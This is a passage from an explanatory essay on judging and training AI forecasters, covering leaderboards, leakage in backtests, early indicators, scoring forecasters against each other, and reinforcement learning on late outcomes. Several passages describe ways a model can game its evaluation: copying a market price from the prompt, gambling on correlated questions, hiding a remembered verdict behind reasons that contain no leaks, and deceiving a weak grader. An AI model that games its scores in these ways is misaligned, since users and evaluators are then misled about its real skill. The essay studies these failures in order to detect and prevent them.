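On the main leaderboard, the prompt for each market question can include the market's price from about ten days earlier. Markets are usually accurate, so a model can score well by repeating that price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 came close to doing this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

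The July post didn't mention copying, and Good Judgment complained that nobody had explored whether the new top systems forecast independently. A month later Dominus calculated that copying the price from the prompt would score about 70.9 on the Brier Index, and copying the price on the day the forecast was due would score about 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

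Copying market prices alone therefore can't explain Cassi's score. The system may still start from the price and improve on it, but the superforecasters also saw the prices and could do the same. One of them wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right.

Most systems fail to improve on the market price. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the market. Looking at those two separately is reasonable because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

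The institute runs its own basic models with and without the market price. They typically score about 68 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than answering 50% every time. Outside entries have not been run both ways, so nobody has shown how Cassi's system would do without market prices.

A company that picks a legal AI for its record on prediction-market questions may be paying partly for the AI's ability to use the market's forecast. Ordinary contract disputes have no prediction market, so the company can't give the AI such a forecast.

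Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test of forecasts for US interest rate decisions. The AI system only matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. The superforecasters did better in September 2025 by staying at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. But one correct forecast is weak evidence. Moving from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064, and if the central bank had not cut rates, a 100% forecast would have received a log score of minus infinity.

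### FutureEval

Metaculus runs a tournament series called FutureEval that avoids both the old baseline and the copying. Each season, ten professional forecasters and many AI bots answer the same new questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots and prefers questions that aren't on other platforms.

Metaculus then combines the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, and compares the teams with a head-to-head score based on the log score. For a yes-or-no question, this is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. A score of 0 is a tie, and a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

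| Season | Bots against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The intervals up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer score, and the summer interval is a rough estimate based on the p-value of 0.935. That p-value is two-sided, so it counts large gaps in either direction. The spring p-value of 0.247 was one-sided and would be about 0.49 if two-sided.

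The professionals clearly won three of the first four seasons. They have never lost, but their lead in 2026 is far too small to distinguish from luck. Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals had led every contest "by a large margin", which was true of most of the earlier seasons but not of spring 2026. But the improvement from spring to summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784), and the summer interval is wider, so either side could be several points better.

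The professionals compare better with the bots when forecasters are ranked individually. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. A team of bots has to be limited to the best ones to keep up with the professionals, since Wilson found that combining all 274 bots gave a score of −12.08. The spring result also depended on a few big wins. Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger.

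Other evidence agrees with the two tests. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judges that language models are now close to the best human forecasters, after writing a year earlier that they couldn't compete. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but that doesn't affect the public leaderboard.

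The best AI systems probably forecast about as well as top humans on short, clearly defined questions. Neither test has many questions like "Will this company win this lawsuit?", where the important evidence is in a private file.

### Gambling for first place

A proper score rewards honest forecasts on average, but a forecaster who wants to finish first may prefer to gamble. Paleka and colleagues describe someone in 2023 who has to forecast US politics in 2025 and thinks each candidate has a 50% chance of winning the presidential election. An honest forecaster would hedge on every question that depends on the election, but a gambler could assume one candidate will win, answer every question accordingly, and have a 50% chance of an excellent score.

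Our legal AI could do this too. Suppose 20 lawsuits all depend on the same disputed clause, so the companies will win all of them or lose all of them, and each result is equally likely. An honest adviser says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. A gambler who says 90% each time gets either 0.01 or 0.81, for an average of 0.41. That average is much worse, but the gambler has an even chance of beating every honest adviser.

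If ten advisers gamble this way and each picks a side at random, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one guesses right and beats all the honest advisers. A company that hires the top-ranked adviser will almost certainly hire a gambler, even if it ranks them by log score.

Gambling for a better score is much harder when the questions are independent. An adviser who says 90% on each of 20 unrelated coin-flip cases would have to be right on at least 15 to beat the score for honestly saying 50%, and the chance of that is about 2%. Correlation between questions therefore makes a test easier to game as well as less informative.

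Giving correlated questions less weight limits how much a lucky guess can raise a score. It also helps to pick the winners on one set of questions and test them on another. Metaculus does this when it chooses the bot team using questions that the professionals don't answer. This only works if the two sets don't depend on the same election or clause.

A company can avoid the problem by paying each adviser, regardless of rank, a fixed fee minus an amount proportional to their Brier score. An adviser's average pay is then highest when every forecast is honest, even if all the cases depend on one clause.

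## Getting an answer before the outcome arrives

A company that pays its adviser by Brier score can't calculate the payment until the verdict. In the lawsuit example, the AI gives its advice in March 2027 and the court may not rule until late 2029. A developer that wants to know this month whether its new legal model is any good can use one of four faster methods, each of which relies on an assumption instead of waiting for the outcome. It can test the model on old cases, look for early signs of how a new case is going, compare the model's forecasts with other people's, or use the model's record on questions that resolve sooner.

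### Testing on cases that are already over

In a backtest, a forecaster answers questions about events that have already happened, using only what people knew at an earlier date. A developer could take 1,000 lawsuits that courts decided last year, give the model each case file as it stood on the day the lawsuit was filed, and have 1,000 Brier scores by the evening. The scores are only meaningful if the model uses no information from after that day, and Paleka and colleagues show how hard this is to ensure.

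Testing forecasters only on questions whose answers are already known can reveal those answers. If a visitor from 2035 asks you whether people will find alien life before 2040, the answer has to be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that it was no. Paleka and colleagues also give a more ordinary example, a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 can rule out "yes", because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026.

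Some published tests contain questions that can be answered just by knowing that they have already resolved. In one dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early, so answering them required no forecasting. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could only have resolved by January 2024 if the answer was yes. In another dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew they had already resolved.

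Writing the questions afterwards from news articles causes a different problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in October. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are this specific, though they admit this is subjective. Even simple programs that sort questions into "yes" and "no" got more than 80% of the dataset right.

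A legal backtest could go wrong in the same way. If the developer uses lawsuits that companies filed in 2025 and courts decided by the end of 2026, most will be cases that ended quickly. Courts can throw out a hopeless claim within months, while a strong one may take years to reach trial. A model could therefore do well by always predicting that the suing company will lose. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. For lawsuits, that means using cases old enough that nearly all have ended, but the law may have changed since.

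Search engines are another source of leakage. A developer can restrict a search to pages from before a certain date, but publishers often update pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to pages dated January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

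Correctly dated pages can also contain hints about later events, because today's search engine selects which old pages to show. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although the date had no strong link with politics until January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology. A simpler search engine that only matches words would avoid this but probably find worse pages. Business data have a similar problem. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures.

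A model's training data may also include events from after its stated knowledge cutoff, the date when the data supposedly end. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023, and when asked about President Biden's 2023 meeting with Xi Jinping, it answered that it had no record of one. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They can't be sure that the answer came from later training data, because the press was already discussing a visit in October and the model may have guessed. Asking only about events after the model's release avoids this problem, but almost no such events can be used to test a model released last week, so its developer still has to wait for outcomes.

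Paleka and colleagues don't claim to have proved that these flaws inflated any published result. If the flaws help every model equally, the models could still be ranked correctly despite inflated scores.

### Measuring leakage

The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier questions, the tester suspects that it memorized the answers. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried this comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs. None of the models could have memorized an answer, but four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, because models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff.

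Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate such knowledge from leakage, no matter how many questions the tester adds. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff. Its score without leakage could be anything from 0.12 to 1, the worst possible score, and the backtest would look the same.

To narrow this down, the tester needs outside information, such as the scores of a second model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. Suppose the first model's Brier score worsens from 0.12 on questions resolved before its training cutoff to 0.20 on those resolved after it, while the second model's worsens from 0.21 to 0.24 on the same questions. If both models' scores would have worsened by the same amount without leakage, 0.03 of the first model's change is legitimate and the other 0.05 is leakage, so its corrected score on the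 earlier questions is 0.17. The second model can be less accurate than the first, but its knowledge must become outdated at the same rate. A model too weak to benefit from recent knowledge will make the leakage look larger than it is.

The other option is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorized outcomes stop at that date, so a jump suggests leakage. This test needs only one model, but it measures leakage just around the cutoff and can miss further leakage elsewhere.

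Zhang and Stadie tested both methods on pairs of models after deliberately leaking answers to one model in each pair. The methods detected the leakage, tracked how much there was, and detected none in the clean models. Among leading commercial models, Zhang and Stadie found one clear case of leakage. They found no significant leakage, at the dates they tested, in five other models that had scored better before the cutoff than after it. So backtests of current models may be less contaminated than the usual check suggests.

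Even a small leak can distort the Brier score a lot, because the score squares the error. Suppose a model with no knowledge of the verdict gives the company a 70% chance of winning, and the company loses. The model's score is 0.49. If a vague memory of the verdict moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 35%, the score falls to about 0.12, a quarter of what it was. The drop is largest for surprising outcomes, which are also the ones a client would most like to know the model can foresee.

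These corrections don't cover web searches. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's written reasons into single claims, looked up when each claim became public, and weighted each one by how much it moved the forecast. If three claims have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the second became public after the permitted date, the leaked share of the total weight is 0.2/0.6, or 33%.

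They tested three models on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs. When the models were only told to respect the date, the leaked shares were 5.2%, 2.7% and 1.0%. Adding a date-filtered search engine raised them to 13.1%, 8.9% and 4.7%. On 827 newer questions, which the models could not have memorized, the leaked shares with search were still 17% to 19%, so those leaks must have come from the pages the search engine found.

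Zhang and colleagues then built a system that checks every claim, searches again when it finds a leak, and bases the final forecast on only the approved claims. This cut the leaked shares on the older questions to between 0.8% and 1.8%, and worsened the average Brier score by at most 0.015. But the system can only check the reasons a model writes down, so a model that remembers the verdict and supports it with reasons that contain no leaks would pass.

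### Early indicators

An early indicator comes from the client's own case, unlike a backtest, which uses other people's cases to grade the model. For example, a preliminary ruling may arrive a year before the verdict. Medical researchers have used early indicators for decades and have learned from painful experience how they fail.

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and people with a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors often prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether these drugs saved lives. It enrolled patients after a drug had already suppressed their extra beats, then assigned them at random to the drug or a placebo. In 1991 Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Although the drugs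 had improved the indicator by suppressing the extra beats, patients on them died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

The extra beats were a warning sign, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways and could cause dangerous rhythms. As a result, a patient who had few extra beats because of a drug was in more danger than one who had few without it.

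The statistician Ross Prentice had stated the condition that this breaks in 1989, in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*. Once we know the indicator, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome:

P(outcome | indicator, treatment) = P(outcome | indicator).

The treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to show up in the indicator. An indicator can predict the outcome, as the extra heartbeats did, without meeting this condition.

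A single indicator rarely captures the whole effect, so Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang combined several in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). They use older data to estimate how a set of short-term results predicts the long-term outcome, then apply that relationship to the short-term results of a new experiment. In a Californian job training programme, employment during the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years. The method requires that Prentice's condition hold for the indicators taken together, and that the indicators relate to the outcome in the same way in the new experiment as in the older data.

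Suppose a legal AI has to choose between a broad lawsuit and a narrow one that contains only the simplest claim. In past cases, companies that won the preliminary ruling went on to win 80% of the time, and those that lost it and filed again won 30% of the time. Narrow lawsuits win the preliminary ruling 90% of the time and broad ones 60%. The predicted chances of winning in the end are therefore

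narrow: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75%

broad: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%.

If narrowing the lawsuit means dropping the company's best argument, a narrow lawsuit that survives the preliminary ruling might win only 50% of the time. Its real chance of winning is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 48%. The advice to narrow the lawsuit would then be worse when judged after three years, even though it looked much better after one.

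The only way to check for this is to wait for final verdicts at least once, in cases where companies followed similar advice. Early indicators therefore work best for routine advice with a long history, and are riskier when a new model recommends things lawyers have rarely tried.

A later forecast can also serve as an early indicator. Suppose an independent litigator reads all the evidence in 2028 and puts the company's chance of winning at q. The grader can give the AI's forecast f a penalty of (f − q)² without waiting for the verdict. As with the ordinary Brier score, the AI minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes, as long as it expects q to equal that probability on average. But if it expects q to be 10 points too high on average, it does so by adding 10 points to its forecast.

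### Scoring forecasters against each other

Sometimes nobody is better informed than the forecasters. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give the example of forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, since no forecaster will live to see the answer. They propose splitting forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and paying each team for getting close to the other's median forecast. They hope the best way to predict what careful people will say is to work out the truth.

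The first study tested this method on questions that did resolve. Forecasters paid to predict other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those paid to predict the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their estimates were used to rank the policies while the pandemic was still going on.

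Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can agree without working hard. Suppose three people get a prize if they all forecast the same number of pandemic deaths. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that only the last option remains stable if everybody expects careful work to lead to the same number and knows that at least one of the three always works hard. They also suggest making forecasters contribute to team discussions, where others would notice laziness.

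Shared mistakes are harder to fix. Scoring a forecaster against the other team's forecast works the same way as scoring it against the litigator's estimate, so a forecaster who expects the other team to say 70% does best by saying 70%. Suppose one legal AI notices a recent appeal ruling that lowers the company's chance of winning to 45%, but expects everyone else to miss the ruling and say 70%. An honest forecast would receive a penalty of (0.45 − 0.70)² = 0.0625, while following the others would receive none. All the forecasters could then get perfect scores while supporting the wrong advice, since at 45% the company should take the $400,000 settlement.

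Karger and colleagues answer that skilled forecasters have less reason to expect such errors from each other, and that a large team would probably find the ruling. If 50 people each have an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But this reasoning depends on the chances being independent and on team members telling each other what they find. Language models that learned from much of the same text may all miss the same ruling. In Kota's experiment, where three models resolved prediction markets, taking a vote hardly improved on the best single model.

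Peer prediction tries to reward knowledge instead of conformity. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) propose in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a separate model called the expert predicts what one participant will answer, both before and after it reads another participant's answer. The second participant's reward is

log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer).

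If reading the answer raises the expert's probability for the first participant's answer from 40% to 60%, the reward is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

In a talk, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Most people first answer three, the ratio of the radii, but the correct answer is four, because going around the large circle adds one rotation. Reciprocal scoring would reward someone who knows the right answer for giving the common one, three. With peer prediction, an answer that explains the extra rotation can still earn a reward, because it may help the expert see how others will go wrong. Someone who believes the answer is three is much less able to help the expert predict an answer of four.

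In experiments, the method separated honest models from deceptive ones even when the expert was over 100 times smaller than the models it was helping to grade. A model that simply judged the answers did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. The method's results are encouraging for cases where the system being graded is more capable than its grader.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes either that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, or that there are many participants and experts with sufficiently varied beliefs. "Honest" here means reporting what you believe, so if every model believes that the circle rotates three times, they can all honestly give the same wrong answer. Collusion is another danger, as is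 information that only one participant has, such as a private case file. In the talk, Qiu and colleagues describe their remedies for these two problems, mainly larger and more varied groups, as closer to heuristics than to robust solutions.

It therefore makes sense to use agreement alongside outcomes. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends this for topics where feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. The grader can check a group's accuracy on the questions that resolve and use agreement for the others.

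### From short questions to long ones

This approach assumes that people who are good at questions that resolve soon are also good at questions that take longer. Anyone who uses a ForecastBench ranking to choose an adviser for a two-year lawsuit is making the same assumption, because a new system's first scores there come from questions that resolve within weeks.

Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to long-term questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that forecasters can't practise on long-term questions, because each one takes years to give them feedback. Forecasters may also learn from short-term questions that things change more slowly than people think, which can mislead them over a decade. Suppose a law has a 1% chance of changing each month. A forecaster who always predicts "no change" will be right on 99%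 of monthly questions, but the chance that the law changes at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some evidence. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, some of them about the year 2100. The first 38 questions have now resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

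Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

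The largest surprises were about AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across this and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. But the forecasters overestimated progress in carbon capture, expecting machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually removed.

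The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so nobody can use these scores to decide which side to believe. Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term questions, since nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. Also, 38 questions are few for telling good forecasters apart, especially when many of them are easy for a method that predicts no change.

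In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. AI researchers underestimated progress less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

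Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but two of Todd's five forecasts were still much too low. One was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very difficult math test, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so many of the forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one.

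AI forecasters seem to have the same problem. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem by the end of the year. These are a small set of famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September.

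Most of these failures have the same cause. A forecaster who underestimates how fast AI will improve will be wrong about mathematics, coding and revenue all at once. The misses therefore count for much less than the same number of unrelated mistakes. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

Forecasts made one year ahead seem to have been more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for most other benchmarks in the survey were also fairly close, though the one for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low.

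An adviser's record on short-term questions is probably good evidence of how it will do on other short-term questions in the same field. That evidence gets weaker as the horizon grows or the field starts to change faster. A client could ask for separate scores on questions that took a month, a year and three years to resolve, though a new model won't have any three-year scores yet.

### Retired models, final decisions and open disputes

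If developers replace their models every year and verdicts take two years or more, no legal model will be graded on the verdicts in cases it advised on while clients can still use it. After the verdict in 2029, the developer could backtest its newest model by giving it the old case file and seeing what it would have advised, but that model may have read about the verdict in training. The substitutes can help a client choose between current models, but none can show how a current model's long-range advice turns out.

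By the time a warning arrives, some decisions can't be reversed. Once the company signs a settlement, the lawsuit is over, even if a document that would have won the case turns up a month later. Similarly, the CAST trial changed what doctors prescribed to later patients, but its results came too late for those who had already died. Backtests and track records are available before the company signs, but they measure how often an adviser is right across many cases, and a company that risks its survival on one decision may not get another. Large irreversible decisions are also rare, so there are few past ones to test an adviser on.

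Other claims may never have an outcome to check them against. Suppose an AI system recommends an alignment research agenda, a plan for finding out how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A backtest would need older agendas that everyone now agrees were sound or unsound. Early indicators, such as citations or good results on today's models, would help only if we knew how well they predict soundness, and nobody can estimate that without first knowing which agendas were sound. Scoring by agreement would reward whatever most researchers already think, and a good forecasting record on elections or lawsuits would be weak evidence that a forecaster understands alignment.

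A grader can still score parts of such a plan. If it predicts that a training method will make a model lie less often, researchers can test this within weeks. But they may agree on the result and still disagree about whether it would hold for a much more capable system that can detect when it is being tested.

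## Training models on outcomes that arrive late

A developer can use scores to improve a model as well as to judge it. Reinforcement learning does this by making the kinds of answers that scored well more likely and those that scored badly less likely. It works very well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds. Grading a forecast or a piece of advice can mean waiting two years for the outcome, so most experiments with forecasting models use past events and hide from the model everything published after the forecast date.

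### From one outcome to one update

Turtel and colleagues describe the basic procedure in *Future-as-Label*. A program writes yes-or-no questions from the news, each with a cutoff date and an answer that becomes known days or weeks later. Training on a question then takes four steps.

1. The model, Qwen3-32B, reads only news from before the cutoff date.
2. It reasons about the question four separate times and gives a probability each time. The four usually differ, because language models choose their words partly at random.
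3. A resolver, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads later news and decides whether the event happened.
4. Each forecast gets its log score minus the average score of the four. The difference is the forecast's advantage. Training makes the words that led to a forecast with a positive advantage more likely, and the words that led to one with a negative advantage less likely.

Training never changes the resolver, and the resolver isn't shown the forecasts. The forecaster therefore can't learn to cause the resolver's mistakes, though they still add noise.

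Suppose the question is whether our company will win its lawsuit, and the four forecasts are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the company wins, the log scores are −0.51, −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11. Their average is −0.30, which gives the advantages in the second column.

| Forecast | Advantage if the company wins | Advantage if it loses | Average if the real chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.21 | +0.59 | +0.03 |
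| 70% | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| 80% | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 90% | +0.19 | −0.79 | −0.10 |

If a model gives a company a 70% chance of winning and the company wins, training pushes the forecast towards 90%, even if 70% was exactly right, because a single outcome gives the best score to the most confident forecast of that outcome. But if 70% of many such companies win, a forecast of 90% loses more on the companies that fail than it gains on those that win, so 70% earns the highest average score. Training therefore produces calibrated forecasts only over many events, and only if the model treats those events as alike.

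Subtracting the group's average score removes some of the effect of luck. Without this step, a surprising loss would give all four forecasts bad scores, and training would discourage the cautious 60% forecast as well as the overconfident 90% one.

Turtel and colleagues trained their model on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on 500 later questions of the same kind and on 293 questions people wrote for Metaculus. Calibration error in this table is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, without squaring.

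| Model | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error | Brier score, Metaculus questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, without this training | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.211 | 0.191 |

The trained model beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. But the starting point was weak, given that always answering 50% scores 0.25. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model hardly helped, so the gain didn't come from averaging out random variation.

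Some of the improvement may have come from correcting the probabilities rather than from better forecasting. Ben, the adviser whose "90%" meant 80%, became as good as Cleo once his clients relabelled his numbers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) makes the same point about trained models. It recommends comparing training with a separate program that only corrects the probabilities, using the same data and computing power. In one study it describes, such a program did better than training a model specifically for forecasting.

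### Drift towards 0% and 100%

The training method in *Future-as-Label* is a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It omits a step in which the original divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. That step puts questions with large and small differences in score on the same scale, but it seriously harms training on forecasts.

In our example, the four log scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 after a win and 0.52 after a loss. Dividing by these numbers makes a win count more than three times as much, relative to a loss, as it did before. If the real chance is 70%, the average advantages become −0.64, −0.09, +0.29 and +0.44, so the 90% forecast now has the highest.

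Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the probability that such training aims at. It takes the real probability of each outcome, divides it by the spread of the scores under that outcome, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For the lawsuit, that gives

(0.7/0.151) / (0.7/0.151 + 0.3/0.521) ≈ 89%.

The formula holds for large groups, so it is only approximate with four forecasts. As the forecasts rise, the difference between the two spreads grows and the target rises too. With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

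In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show how large the drift can get. They made up 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own fixed chance of a "yes". The model could answer anything from 1% to 99%. With the original GRPO, it ended up answering 1% for every category with a chance below 50% and 99% for every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then used real experiments to train a language model to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. The error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

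The overconfident models were on the right side of 50% about as often as the calibrated ones. A developer who only counted correct answers wouldn't notice the overconfidence, but a client deciding whether to accept a settlement might lose a lot of money.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, had already run into this problem with questions from Polymarket. After training with the original GRPO, 39.3% of a model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, the model wrote that this was almost impossible and gave a probability of 0.000. Leaving out the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but the model began to switch between English and Chinese mid-sentence and to write broken phrases. Penalties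 for gibberish, foreign text and missing explanations reduced these faults but did not eliminate them.

Training on the same question more than once can also make a model's forecasts extreme. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each Polymarket question only once, in order of date, because a second pass let it learn the answers instead of how to forecast. The order may matter less than the repetition. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order.

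The reward also can't separate a good argument from a lucky one. If the model reaches 90% because it misread the contract, and the company wins, training reinforces the misreading along with the forecast. Xu et al. warn that this can teach a model to write reasons that explain the known result instead of reasoning from what people knew at the time. Over many cases, bad arguments should fail more often than good ones, but that again depends on having enough different cases.

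### Thousands of questions, fewer separate events

The outcomes of training questions often share a cause. The forecast dates in *Future-as-Label* run from July 2024 to January 2025, which includes a US presidential election, so many of the political and economic questions probably depended partly on who won. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns to predict economic indicators during a boom and then fails in a recession.

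Turtel and colleagues update the model on 32 events at a time. If the results of those events have a correlation of 0.3, the standard correction for correlated questions implies that they contain only as much information as 32/(1 + 31 × 0.3) ≈ 3 independent events. Comparing the four forecasts for each event doesn't help, because all four are graded against the same outcome. If a ruling on one disputed clause decides every lawsuit in a batch in favor of the companies that sued, every comparison in the batch pushes the model towards predicting that such companies win.

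Developers can try to remove similar questions. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups questions that are similar in meaning, keeps one from each group, and balances the number of questions across subjects. This removes near-duplicates, but the answers to the remaining questions can still depend on the same event. For example, a central bank's decision can affect both mortgage rates and a builder's profits.

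A developer can also get several training examples from each event by having the model forecast it on different dates before it resolves. Ye and colleagues did this with 1,028 events, which gave them 3,965 forecasting tasks. For each forecast, the model searched the news available on that date, and they scored all forecasts of an event against the same outcome. They also trained a comparison model on the same events, using only one date for each.

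The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the scores above. The original model scored 0.731, the one trained on single dates 0.668, and the one trained on several dates 0.626. The gain from using several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event resolved, but only 0.017 for those made within three days. That is encouraging for questions with long lags, although the long lags here were a matter of weeks. The trained model's log score was still 0.40 worse than the market's.

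Asking about each of the 1,028 events on four dates adds new situations to learn from, but no new outcomes. If the events came from an unusual period, the extra questions don't correct for that.

### What to ask and what to reward

Yes-or-no questions have a drawback in training because a model can be right half the time by guessing. Chandak and colleagues instead used open questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine in July 2025. A correct answer to such a question probably reflects some understanding.

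A language model wrote about 745,000 candidate questions from about 248,000 news articles. After other checks, more than 40% of the selected questions still contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting. The final set had 52,183 questions.

The model gives its best guess and a probability q that the guess is right. A natural reward, adapted from the Brier score, is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct guess and −q² for a wrong one. A model whose guess has a chance p of being right, and which honestly reports q = p, can expect

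p[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p² = p².

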